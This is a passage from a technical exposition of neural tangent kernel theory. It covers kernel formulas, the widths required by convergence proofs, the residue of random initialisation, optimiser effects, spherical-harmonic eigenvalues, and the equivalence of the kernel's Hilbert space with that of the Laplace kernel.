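The corresponding average of the activations is

Σ = [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/π.

These two functions are known as the arc-cosine kernels of degree 0 and 1. The recursion combines them into

K(θ) = cos θ · Σ̇ + Σ = [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/π.

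| θ | First-layer term, cos θ · Σ̇ | Output-layer term, Σ | K(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0 | 1/π ≈ 0.32 | 1/π ≈ 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No unit is active on both of two opposite inputs, so a training step on one doesn't change the output at the other. For inputs separated by an angle between about 113° and 180°, the kernel is slightly negative, so a step that raises the output at one input slightly lowers it at the other. The kernel reaches its minimum of about −0.14 near 143°.

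Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*, give the formula for a network with biases and inputs of any length. It amounts to appending a 1 to each input, so that z = (x, 1), and taking

‖z‖ ‖z′‖ K(ψ) + 1,

where ψ is the angle between z and z′. The final 1 comes from the output bias. They also prove that this kernel is positive definite in the strict sense on any bounded set. The matrix K(X, X) is therefore invertible whenever the training inputs are distinct, so the NTK interpolator exists for any labels.

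### From a fixed kernel to a trained network

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues holds for any fixed training time as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. It does not give a width at which the approximation becomes accurate, and it does not cover the end of training, where the network interpolates.

Arora and colleagues closed both gaps for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with equal hidden widths. For a fixed test input of length one, with high probability over the initial weights, the prediction after infinitely long training differs from K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y by at most a chosen ε. The sufficient width is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the training inputs. The theorem also requires a small output multiplier to bring the random initial output close to zero. By itself,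 a small multiplier makes training less lazy, so the required width increases as the multiplier shrinks.

The required width depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm, so the guarantee extends to exponentially many test points at once, but not to every input in a continuous region. Lai and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and zero-output initialisation, the output of a sufficiently wide network stays within ε of the kernel solution at every input in a bounded set and at every training time. The network's test error therefore stays close to the kernel method's, whether training stops early or continues to interpolation. The theorem gives no explicit width.

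*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) extends the uniform result to deep ReLU networks with ordinary random initialisation. The limiting function follows the same kernel equation but starts as a random draw from a Gaussian process, so it remains random even at infinite width.

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, give an explicit rate for networks with one hidden layer of width m, a smooth, bounded nonlinearity and ordinary Gaussian initialisation. For any fixed training time, the squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the network's output at one test point and its Gaussian limit is of order (log m)/m. This squared distance is the smallest mean squared difference achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions.

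The bound of Mosig García and colleagues also contains a term that grows as the eighth power of the training time. This term comes from rare initialisations for which they have no lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. It stays negligible if the training time grows no faster than a power of the width, but the bound is uninformative for infinitely long training at a fixed width. They do not know whether the eighth power is necessary.

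### How much width the proofs require

Zhu used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove convergence for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem covers smooth, bounded nonlinearities such as tanh, with paired output weights of ±1 and biases that stay fixed. With high probability, the sum of squared training errors after time t is at most ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2).

The required width follows from the movement of the units. Each unit moves by at most a constant times √n‖y‖/(λ₀√m), so the n × n matrix of tangent-kernel values changes by at most n times a quantity of that order. The proof needs this change to stay below λ₀/4. Solving for m gives

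m ≥ C n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴,

or roughly n⁴/λ₀⁴ when the labels are of order one. Zhu evaluated the condition for tanh networks with inputs placed at random on a sphere. For 16 examples in 8 dimensions, λ₀ was between 0.048 and 0.066, and the required width was at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units. For 32 examples in 16 dimensions it was between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. Keeping the initial kernel matrix close to its limit is much cheaper, and needs between about 10⁸ and 10⁹ units in the same examples. Most of the requirement thus comes from bounding the kernel's drift during training.

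Other results need less width. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* shows that, for a ReLU network with L hidden layers, a width of order (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ) brings the initial tangent kernel at any two inputs of length at most one within (L + 1)ε of the NTK, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) states that a width of order 1/λ₀², with an unspecified constant, is sufficient for the whole of training.

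Classification can require far less width. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) showed in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that the width need only grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, provided the limiting kernel separates the classes with a margin. But their result concerns the share of misclassified inputs and does not show that the network approaches the NTK interpolator, which must match numerical labels exactly.

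All these widths are sufficient, but none of the theorems shows that a narrower network must leave the kernel regime. The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from worst-case bounds at several steps of the proof, so it is a poor estimate of the width at which the approximation starts to work. Still, it means that this theorem does not cover any network in actual use.

### Corrections at finite width

At initialisation, a finite network's tangent kernel fluctuates from one random draw to the next, typically by about 1/√m. In a deep network, the average over draws can also differ from the limiting NTK, by an amount of order 1/m. The kernel also changes during training.

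In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) compute finite-width effects as a series in powers of 1/m, using the diagrams with which physicists track particle interactions. The leading term is the infinite-width kernel, and the next term introduces randomness, kernel change and feature learning. For ReLU, the average of K(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at any width, but the average of K(x, x′) for two different inputs needs correcting.

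The first-order correction was tested on 100,000 random networks at each of several widths, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The corrected formula matched the average kernel in the fourth layer at widths of about 20 and above. Because this average is over untrained networks, the match does not show that a single network of width 20 would train like its kernel, so it does not conflict with the much larger widths in the convergence proofs.

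### Keeping feature learning at infinite width

In practice, most networks use the standard parametrisation, which omits the factors 1/√m and draws the weights with variance 1/m. The initial function has the same distribution, but the gradients for these weights are √m times larger, so their contribution to the tangent kernel is m times larger. The learning rate must shrink accordingly. Jacot and colleagues note that a learning rate of 1 in their parametrisation behaves much like 0.01 in a standard network of width 100.

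With such small steps, standard networks also become lazy as they get wider. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that practical networks escape this limit because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied parametrisations that set the multiplier, the initial variance and the learning rate as powers of the width. They proved that, at infinite width, every such parametrisation that trains stably and does not stay at its initial function leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, but never both, and that the choice of powers determines which. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended this division to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. For these optimisers, the limit without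 feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime.

Yang and Hu's maximal-update parametrisation (µP) sets these scales layer by layer so that training changes both the output and the hidden features by amounts that stay of order one as the width grows. "Maximal" means that a larger scale in any layer would make the activations or their updates grow without bound. In a network with one hidden layer, µP corresponds to the mean-field factor 1/m.

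## The function reached at the end of training

When the tangent kernel stays fixed, the equation for the network's outputs is linear and has an exact solution, which gives the learned function at every moment of training. That function depends on the labels, the kernel and the function f₀ that the network computed before training.

### Solving the training equation

The formulas are simplest if the loss is half the mean of the squared errors instead of half their sum. This slows training by a factor of n and does not change where it ends. Write K alone for the matrix K(X, X), and let rₜ = y − fₜ(X) be the vector of training errors at time t. Then

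drₜ/dt = −(1/n) K rₜ, so rₜ = e^(−tK/n) r₀.

The matrix exponential acts on each eigenvector of K separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the error shrinks as e^(−μt/n). At any other input x, the output changes at the rate K(x, X)rₜ/n, and integrating this from 0 to t gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)(I − e^(−tK/n))K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses this solution to describe wide networks throughout training. For gradient descent with step size η, the matrix (I − ηK/n)ᵏ replaces the exponential after k steps. It tends to zero as k grows if η is less than 2n divided by the largest eigenvalue of K.

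If K is invertible, the exponential also vanishes as t grows, which leaves

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The second term is the smallest-norm correction that fits the initial errors, so f∞ minimises ‖f − f₀‖ among the functions f that match every label and differ from f₀ by a member of the RKHS. It equals the NTK interpolator K(x, X)K⁻¹y only when f₀ is a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, xᵢ). This condition holds for f₀ = 0, but practically never for a random initial function.

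The function reached does not depend on using the squared loss. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* proves that gradient flow on the linearised network reaches the same function for any differentiable loss whose gradient vanishes only at the labels. Changing the loss changes the path, but the gradients stay in the span of the same tangent features. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 500 units was trained on four points of the curve sin(4x), once with the squared loss and once with the fourth power of the error. The two trained functions were nearly identical at 500 test points. The proof does not cover the logistic loss, which has no finite minimum.

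### An example with two training points

Take two perpendicular inputs of length one, labelled +1 and −1, and the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases. The kernel is 2 between each input and itself and 1/π between the two, so

K = [2, 1/π; 1/π, 2].

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2 + 1/π ≈ 2.318, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2 − 1/π ≈ 1.682. The label vector is (1, −1), so K⁻¹y = (0.595, −0.595), and training from zero output ends at

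f∞(x) = 0.595 · [K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between x and the two training inputs.

Halfway between the inputs, the two kernel values are equal and the prediction is 0. At 30° from the first input and 60° from the second, the kernel values are 1.60 and 0.94, so the prediction is 0.39. Linear interpolation in the angle would give 0.33. Directly opposite the first input, the prediction is −0.19, whereas the minimum-norm linear fit would give −1.

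The error along (1, 1) decays at a rate proportional to 2.318 and the error along (1, −1) at a rate proportional to 1.682. With labels of opposite sign and a zero start, the error lies entirely along (1, −1), the slower direction, so fₜ is f∞ multiplied by 1 − e^(−0.841t). If both labels were +1, the network would fit them about 38% faster. The kernel between the two inputs is positive, so a step that raises one output also raises the other, which speeds up fitting when the labels agree and slows it when they differ. The squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y is also smaller for equal labels (0.86) than for opposite ones (1.19).

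### What remains of a random start

Rearranging the formula for f∞ separates the part that depends on the labels from the part that does not:

f∞(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)].

The bracketed term is what remains of the random initialisation after training. It is the initial function minus the kernel interpolant of that function's values at the training inputs, so it is zero at every training input and training cannot remove it.

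Suppose that, in the two-point example, the initial function is 0.5 at both training inputs and 0.8 halfway between them. Kernel interpolation of the two 0.5 values gives 0.55 at the halfway point. Training removes this 0.55 from the initial 0.8, so the network predicts 0.25 there instead of 0.

On average, this leftover can only add error. It is linear in f₀, so if f₀ averages to zero over random starts, the leftover does too. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* proves that the expected squared error is therefore the error of the NTK interpolator plus the mean square of the leftover. It also checks this decomposition on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained on ten points from sin(4x). When the network started from large random weights, the trained function fluctuated between the points, and the formula accurately predicted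 the fluctuations. They came mainly from the high-frequency components of f₀, which ten points constrain poorly.

Learning a target f* from a nonzero initial function f₀ produces the same error as learning f* − f₀ from zero. A nonzero start would therefore make the task easier if f₀ were close to the target, but random initialisation supplies a function unrelated to the target.

In a homogeneous network of degree D, multiplying the initial weights by α multiplies f₀ by α^D and the kernel by α^(2(D−1)). The kernel's factor cancels between K(x, X) and K⁻¹, so the NTK interpolator stays the same while the leftover grows as α^D. In the two-point example, D is 2, so doubling the weights raises the leftover from 0.25 to about 1, as large as the labels. A very wide network can still train lazily at these scales without ending near the NTK interpolator.

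In *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020) prove matching upper and lower bounds on this growth for wide ReLU networks. If the biases are also random, the bounds grow only in proportion to the scale. They tested the prediction on 100 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones, using networks with two and three layers of weights and widths of 4,000 and 2,000. All the networks reached a training error below 10⁻⁵. At small scales their test error was close to the kernel interpolator's, and at larger scales it grew roughly as α^(2D), the square of the leftover.

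### How slowly more data removes it

Adding training inputs constrains f₀ at more points and shrinks the leftover. The rate depends on how rough f₀ is relative to the kernel. Chen and colleagues measure this with power spaces. The s-power space contains the functions Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ for which

Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢˢ

is finite, where λᵢ and eᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the NTK. The space with s = 1 is the RKHS, the space with s = 0 contains every function with a finite mean square, and a larger s requires a smoother function.

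For a ReLU network of infinite width, f₀ is a random draw from a Gaussian process. On a d-dimensional sphere, the covariance of this process has the same eigenfunctions as the NTK. Its i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−(d+3)/d), compared with i^(−(d+1)/d) for the NTK. The first of these is also the variance of cᵢ, so the expected value of the sum above behaves like

Σᵢ i^((s(d+1) − (d+3))/d).

This is finite exactly when the exponent is below −1, that is, when s < 3/(d + 1). Chen and colleagues prove that f₀ lies in the s-power space with probability one when s is below this threshold and with probability zero otherwise. Their proof covers networks with a bias in the first layer and inputs in a bounded region of ordinary d-dimensional space.

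In two or more dimensions, f₀ is therefore too rough to belong to the RKHS. Training adds only functions from the RKHS, so f∞ remains as rough as f₀ however smooth the target is. For smooth targets, the squared error is at least of order

n^(−3/(d+3)),

even if training stops early at a well-chosen time that grows with n. The proof of this lower bound uses a slightly different setting, with inputs uniform on a d-dimensional sphere, noisy labels and no first-layer bias. For the original network with a bias, Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound.

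Halving an error that falls at this rate takes about 20 times as much data at d = 10 (a factor of 2^(13/3)) and about 20 billion times as much at d = 100. With a zero start and a target in the RKHS, their general bound for early stopping gives an error of order n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)) or better, so about four times as much data is enough at d = 10.

In simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, wide networks learned the squared sum of the input's coordinates from noisy labels. Even at the best stopping time, the error fell more slowly with n after an ordinary random start than after a zero-output start. Chen and colleagues also estimated the smoothness s of the labels in three image datasets, relative to the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They found 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR-10, all far above the threshold 3/(d + 1), which is below 0.004 when d is the number of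 pixel values. If real networks followed the kernel theory, they should therefore perform very badly after a random start. Ordinary networks perform well, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against the theory.

That inference depends on the choice of d. The theorems assume that the inputs fill a d-dimensional region or sphere, with a density bounded away from zero. Images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so the number of pixels probably overstates the relevant dimension. The lower bound also has an unspecified constant. If the leftover is small relative to the labels from the beginning, it does little harm even if it shrinks slowly.

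### Ways to remove the leftover

Pairing units with opposite output weights makes f₀ zero, but in a deep network it matters which parts one duplicates. If only the units of the last hidden layer have partners, each pair shares the layers below. A change in a shared weight then affects the two partners' contributions by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel. The lower layers drop out of the tangent kernel, while the contributions of the top two layers double. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* avoids this by duplicating the whole network and training

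(1/√2) f(x; w) − (1/√2) f(x; w′), with w = w′ at the start.

Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so their sum equals the original kernel, but the network has twice as many weights. On 400 examples of Boston house prices, this change greatly reduced the test error of a network with 100,000 hidden units.

Subtracting f₀ from the output also leaves the kernel unchanged, but it requires keeping the initial weights and evaluating the network twice for every prediction. Nonnenmacher and colleagues propose a method that avoids this extra computation at prediction time. They retrain from the same random draw, scaling the initial weights down each time, until the validation error stops improving or training becomes too slow. This shrinks the leftover without eliminating it, and at a given width a smaller scale can also take the network out of the kernel regime.

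Averaging the predictions of networks trained from different random seeds reduces the leftover from initialisation because it has mean zero. At infinite width, all the networks share one kernel, so averaging M of them divides the mean square of the leftover by M, and the average over all seeds is the NTK interpolator. At finite width, the tangent kernel also varies from seed to seed, so the average may not converge to exactly that function.

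### Why trained networks are not Bayesian samples

The spread of predictions across seeds resembles the uncertainty of a Bayesian model. A Bayesian could take the random initial function as the prior and condition it on the labels. With Σ for the covariance of f₀, the posterior at x would be Gaussian with

mean Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹y and variance Σ(x, x) − Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹Σ(X, x).

Gradient flow also produces a Gaussian distribution over seeds, but its mean uses the NTK in place of Σ. Its variance is that of the leftover:

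Σ(x, x) − 2bΣ(X, x) + bΣ(X, X)bᵀ, where b = K(x, X)K⁻¹.

Training uses the weights in the row b to predict f₀(x) from the values f₀(X). The weights that minimise the variance across trained networks are Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹, and they give the Bayesian posterior variance. The variance across trained networks is therefore never smaller than the posterior variance for the same prior.

In the two-point example, the difference is slight. Halfway between the inputs, the standard deviation is 0.368 across trained networks and 0.366 in the posterior. At 30° from the first input, the mean predictions are 0.393 and 0.399, respectively.

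Lee and colleagues point out that training only the last layer gives exact posterior samples, because the tangent kernel is then Σ. When all layers train, the distribution generally does not correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, restore a posterior interpretation by adding to each network a random function that training does not change. If this function raises the covariance at initialisation from Σ to K, the variance formula above becomes the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with covariance K. They prove that, at infinite width, the modified ensemble makes more conservative predictions than an ordinary one.

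### Dependence on the optimiser

Some changes to gradient descent do not affect where it ends. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that, for linear models, gradient descent still reaches the fitting solution nearest the starting weights when each gradient is computed on a random batch of examples. The step size does not matter either, provided training converges. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, also preserves the result when the weights start at zero.

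Adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight. AdaGrad divides each component by the square root of the sum of its past squares, and Adam uses running averages instead of sums. If the rescaling is a fixed positive definite matrix P, the tangent kernel becomes

K_P(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·P∇f(x′; w₀),

and training from zero output reaches the smallest-norm interpolator for K_P instead of K.

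In the linear model with the single training input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient flow from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). AdaGrad halves the second component of each gradient relative to the first, so it moves along (1, 1) and ends at (5/3, 5/3). These weights also fit the label, but their prediction on the new input (1, 0) is 5/3 instead of 1.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues extend this calculation to wide networks. If the rescaling changes during training, the end point also depends on the path, so even the batch size can affect it. In their MNIST experiments, changing the batch size made little difference with plain gradient descent but a noticeable one with AdaGrad. Networks trained with AdaGrad or Adam also had higher test errors than those trained with gradient descent, although all fitted the training data almost perfectly.

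A different rescaling does not always change the learned function. Mirror flow follows

dw/dt = −(∇²Φ(w))⁻¹∇L(w)

for a convex function Φ, called the potential. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, studied potentials that add up the same function of each weight's displacement. In a very wide network each weight moves so little that only the potential's curvature at the start matters. This curvature is the same for every weight, so mirror flow reaches the same function as gradient flow.

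The result changes if the potential's argument is multiplied by the width, because even tiny displacements then reach regions where the potential's curvature varies. The weights still barely move, but training generally does not select the function with the smallest norm in any RKHS. Small weight movement therefore implies that training is equivalent to a kernel method under gradient flow, but not under every optimiser.

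Adam and similar methods raise the same difficulty. *Tensor Programs IVb* finds that, in the infinite-width limit without feature learning, these methods change the network's output at a rate given by a nonlinear function of the training errors, whereas gradient descent multiplies the errors by a fixed matrix. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component, this function simplifies to a kernel times the sign of the error when each step uses one example, but not when it uses a larger batch.

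Training with Adam may also fall outside this limit. Very wide networks in the standard parametrisation, which are lazy under gradient descent, learn features under Adam at its largest stable learning rate. The NTK interpolator then no longer describes the trained network, and adaptive steps can be an advantage. In experiments with diagonal networks, in which each input coordinate has its own product of weights, *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam's bias can help recover a target that depends on only a few coordinates.

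## What the kernel's Hilbert space contains and what its norm penalises

The NTK interpolator minimises the squared norm Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ among the functions that fit the labels, so its inductive bias depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Both have a simple description if the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

### Spherical harmonics as frequencies

On the unit circle (d = 2), any reasonable function is a sum of the waves cos kθ and sin kθ. Spherical harmonics play the same role on higher-dimensional spheres. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates, restricted to the sphere and orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The constants have degree 0, the coordinates x₁, …, x_d have degree 1, and x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² have degree 2. Harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster, so k acts as a frequency. There are 2k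 + 1 independent harmonics of degree k in three dimensions, and in d dimensions their number grows as k^(d−2).

These harmonics are eigenfunctions of the NTK because the kernel has no preferred direction. The first-layer weights are Gaussian, with the same distribution in every direction, so the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. Rotating a function before averaging it against such a kernel therefore gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Rotations turn a harmonic of degree k into other harmonics of degree k, and the rotated copies of any one of them span all the rest, so the averaging must multiply every harmonic of degree k by the same factor μ_k. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that adding biases initialised at zero preserves this symmetry.

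Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, give the eigenvalue as an integral. If κ(t) is the kernel as a function of t = cos θ, then

μ_k = C ∫ κ(t) P_k(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, for t from −1 to 1,

where P_k is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions and C depends only on d. In three dimensions C = ½ and the last factor disappears. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, the integral then gives the values below. The biases here are in the hidden layer and start at zero. An output bias would change only the eigenvalue of degree 0.

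| Degree k | μ_k without biases | μ_k with biases | Squared norm relative to degree 1, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0078 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 | 235 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 1,550 |

### Why the eigenvalues decay as k^(−d)

Geifman and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, every eigenvalue is positive and μ_k lies between two constant multiples of k^(−d) for large k. In three dimensions, this rate means that a degree-10 component adds about 10³ = 1,000 times as much to the squared norm as a degree-1 component of equal size, up to constants. The actual ratio, given in the table, is about 1,550.

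Bietti and Bach derive the eigenvalues' decay rate from the kernel's behaviour where the two inputs nearly coincide. For small angles, the two-layer kernel without biases is approximately 2 − θ/π, so it has a corner at θ = 0. Representing a corner takes many high frequencies; the Fourier coefficients of a triangle wave, for example, shrink only as k^(−2). Their general theorem covers kernels for which κ(1 − t) is a polynomial plus a leading term ct^ν for small t, where ν is not a whole number. The eigenvalues then decay as k^(−d−2ν+1), unless a matching term where the inputs are nearly opposite cancels this for the even or odd degrees. Since θ is about √(2t), a term linear in θ means ν = ½, which gives k^(−d).

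The sharp peak comes from training the hidden layer. That layer's term in the kernel depends on the slopes of the ReLUs, and even a small rotation of the input switches some units on or off. Training only the output weights gives the kernel Σ, which is approximately 1 − θ²/2 for small angles. Its lowest fractional power is t^(3/2), so its eigenvalues decay as k^(−d−2).

### What the norm requires of a function

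A function's energy at degree k is the sum of its squared coefficients at that degree. With eigenvalues of order k^(−d), the function belongs to the RKHS if the sum over k of k^d times this energy is finite. Differentiating cos kθ multiplies its amplitude by k, so taking s derivatives multiplies the energy by k^(2s). Setting 2s = d shows that a function needs about d/2 derivatives with finite mean square. When d is odd, d/2 is not an integer, and the factor k^(2s) defines the fractional derivative. *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (2023) states as a lemma that the RKHS of the ReLU NTK with biases is the Sobolev space of order d/2, which is the set of functions whose derivatives up to order d/2 have finite mean square, and that the two spaces have equivalent norms.

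For images with 784 pixels, a function would need 392 derivatives to belong to the RKHS. Any kernel on the sphere whose eigenvalues follow a power law requires nearly as many. K(x, x) is the sum of all the eigenvalues, each counted once for every harmonic. There are about k^(d−2) harmonics of degree k, so the sum is finite only if μ_k falls faster than k^(−(d−1)), which means that functions in the corresponding space must have more than (d − 1)/2 derivatives. The ReLU NTK requires only half a derivative more than this bound, so its RKHS is nearly as large as that of any such kernel. It also contains every infinitely differentiable function on the sphere, although the norms of these functions may be very large.

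Functions in the space can nevertheless change abruptly. By the reproducing property,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)).

For the two-layer kernel without biases, the square root is about √(2θ/π), or 0.08 at an angle of 0.01 radians. For the kernel obtained by training only the output weights, it is about θ, or 0.01. The function K(·, x) − K(·, x′) attains the bound, so with the first kernel, functions of norm one can be arbitrarily steep over short distances. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) describes a trade-off in which training the hidden layer enlarges the set of functions the kernel can represent but weakens the guarantee of smoothness.

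### The Laplace kernel has the same functions

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖) with c > 0, is a standard kernel that predates the NTK. It also has a sharp peak where its inputs coincide, because it falls linearly with distance when the distance is small. Geifman and colleagues prove that, on the sphere, its eigenvalues also decay as k^(−d). They conclude that its RKHS contains exactly the same functions as the RKHS of the NTK with one hidden layer and biases. For deeper networks, they show that the NTK's RKHS is at least as large as the Laplace kernel's.

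Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, complete the result by proving that the two spaces are equal at every fixed depth. Their proof writes each kernel as a power series in cos θ. The coefficient of (cos θ)^n decays as n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at least as fast for the NTK. Subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves only positive coefficients, so the difference is a positive definite kernel. This implies that every function in the NTK's space also belongs to the Laplace kernel's.

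The NTK and the Laplace kernel have the same set of functions, but their norms agree only up to constant factors, and the ratio between the norms varies from one function to another. The two kernels can therefore have different minimum-norm interpolators for the same data. The Laplace kernel's interpolator also depends on its parameter c, which does not change the function set. Lencevičius (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, tried to match the two kernels numerically and found that the NTK's bias parameter was important for making them agree.

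In practice the difference can be small. Bietti and Bach trained ridge regression on 50,000 MNIST images and tuned the penalty on held-out data. Test accuracy was 98.39% with a Laplace kernel and 98.49% with the two-layer NTK. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it was 90.38% and 90.65% respectively.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖²), is smooth at x = x′. Its eigenvalues decay exponentially and its RKHS contains only infinitely smooth functions, so it is strictly smaller than the NTK's. Geifman and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/μ_k to learn a component of degree k. This number is about k^d for the NTK and the Laplace kernel but grows exponentially with k for the Gaussian kernel. They use this difference to explain an earlier experiment by Mikhail Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal, in which neural networks fitted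 random labels about as quickly as the Laplace kernel did.

Some kernels have a sharper peak than the NTK. Chen and Xu show that raising the distance in the Laplace kernel to a power γ < 1 gives a Hilbert space at least as large as the NTK's. The NTK is not unusual among kernels, since it is rougher than the Gaussian and smoother than some other standard choices.

### Depth leaves the function set unchanged

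Deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer units than shallow ones need. Bietti and Bach show that this advantage does not carry over to the function set of the fully connected ReLU NTK. In the normalisation used here, the recursion for a network with L layers of weights and no biases involves two functions, the arc-cosine kernels κ₀ and κ₁. Near t = 0 they behave as

κ₀(1 − t) ≈ 1 − (√2/π)√t and κ₁(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + (2√2/(3π))t^(3/2).

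Each new layer passes the cosine between two inputs through κ₁, which leaves a small t almost unchanged. It also multiplies the NTK of the layers below by a factor of the form κ₀, which again contributes a term in √t. The expansion of the deep kernel is therefore

κ_L(1 − t) ≈ L − (√2/π) · (L(L − 1)/2) · √t.

Depth changes the coefficient of √t but not the exponent ½, which alone determines the rate k^(−d). Adding layers therefore doesn't change which functions have finite norm, except that a third layer restores the odd frequencies missing from a two-layer network without biases.

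Depth also made little difference in experiments. With kernels of two to five layers, Bietti and Bach obtained accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST, and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell slightly with each added layer. They conclude that the kernel regime does not satisfactorily explain the power of depth in fully connected networks.

The argument concerns only which functions the space contains, not the constants in its norm. If we divide the kernel by L so that K(x, x) = 1, the coefficient of √t is proportional to L − 1. The formulas of Chen and Xu give the same proportionality for networks with biases of the same scale as the weights. For a ten-layer kernel of this kind, the squared norm of a very high-frequency component is therefore about one-ninth of its value for the normalised two-layer kernel. Depth makes the kernel's peak sharper, much as a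 larger c does in the Laplace kernel, and this can change the interpolator without changing the space that contains it.

Whether a function belongs to the space also depends entirely on its behaviour at arbitrarily high frequencies, about which we can learn little from a finite sample. In 784 dimensions there are 307,719 independent harmonics of degree 2 alone, about five times the number of training images in MNIST. The eigenvalues of the lowest few degrees then matter more than how fast the rest decay, and these eigenvalues do depend on depth.

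Off the sphere, the length of the input matters too. Bietti and Mairal show that every function in the RKHS of the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases has the form

f(x) = ‖x‖ g(x/‖x‖),

where g belongs to the corresponding space on the sphere and has the same norm. Doubling an input therefore doubles the output, which is not true of functions in the Laplace kernel's space. Appending a constant coordinate to the input removes the restriction. Geifman and colleagues found that the difference between the two kernels off the sphere had little effect in experiments with suitably normalised data.

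### Very deep networks

The equivalence holds at each fixed depth, but its constants depend on the depth, and the kernel degenerates as the depth increases. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) study this limit in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*. For most variances of the initial weights and biases, the kernel converges exponentially fast to the same value for all pairs of inputs, which makes K(X, X) nearly singular.

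At a boundary they call the edge of chaos, the convergence is much slower. For ReLU without biases, this boundary is the normalisation with the factor √2 used above. After division by the depth, and for inputs of equal length, the limiting kernel is proportional to 1 when the two inputs are identical and to some λ between 0 and 1 when they differ. It therefore records whether two inputs are the same but not how similar they are. Substituting it into the formula for the interpolator gives

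f(x) = λ Σᵢ yᵢ / (1 − λ + nλ)

at every new input. The interpolator still fits all the training labels, yet everywhere else it predicts a constant close to their mean.

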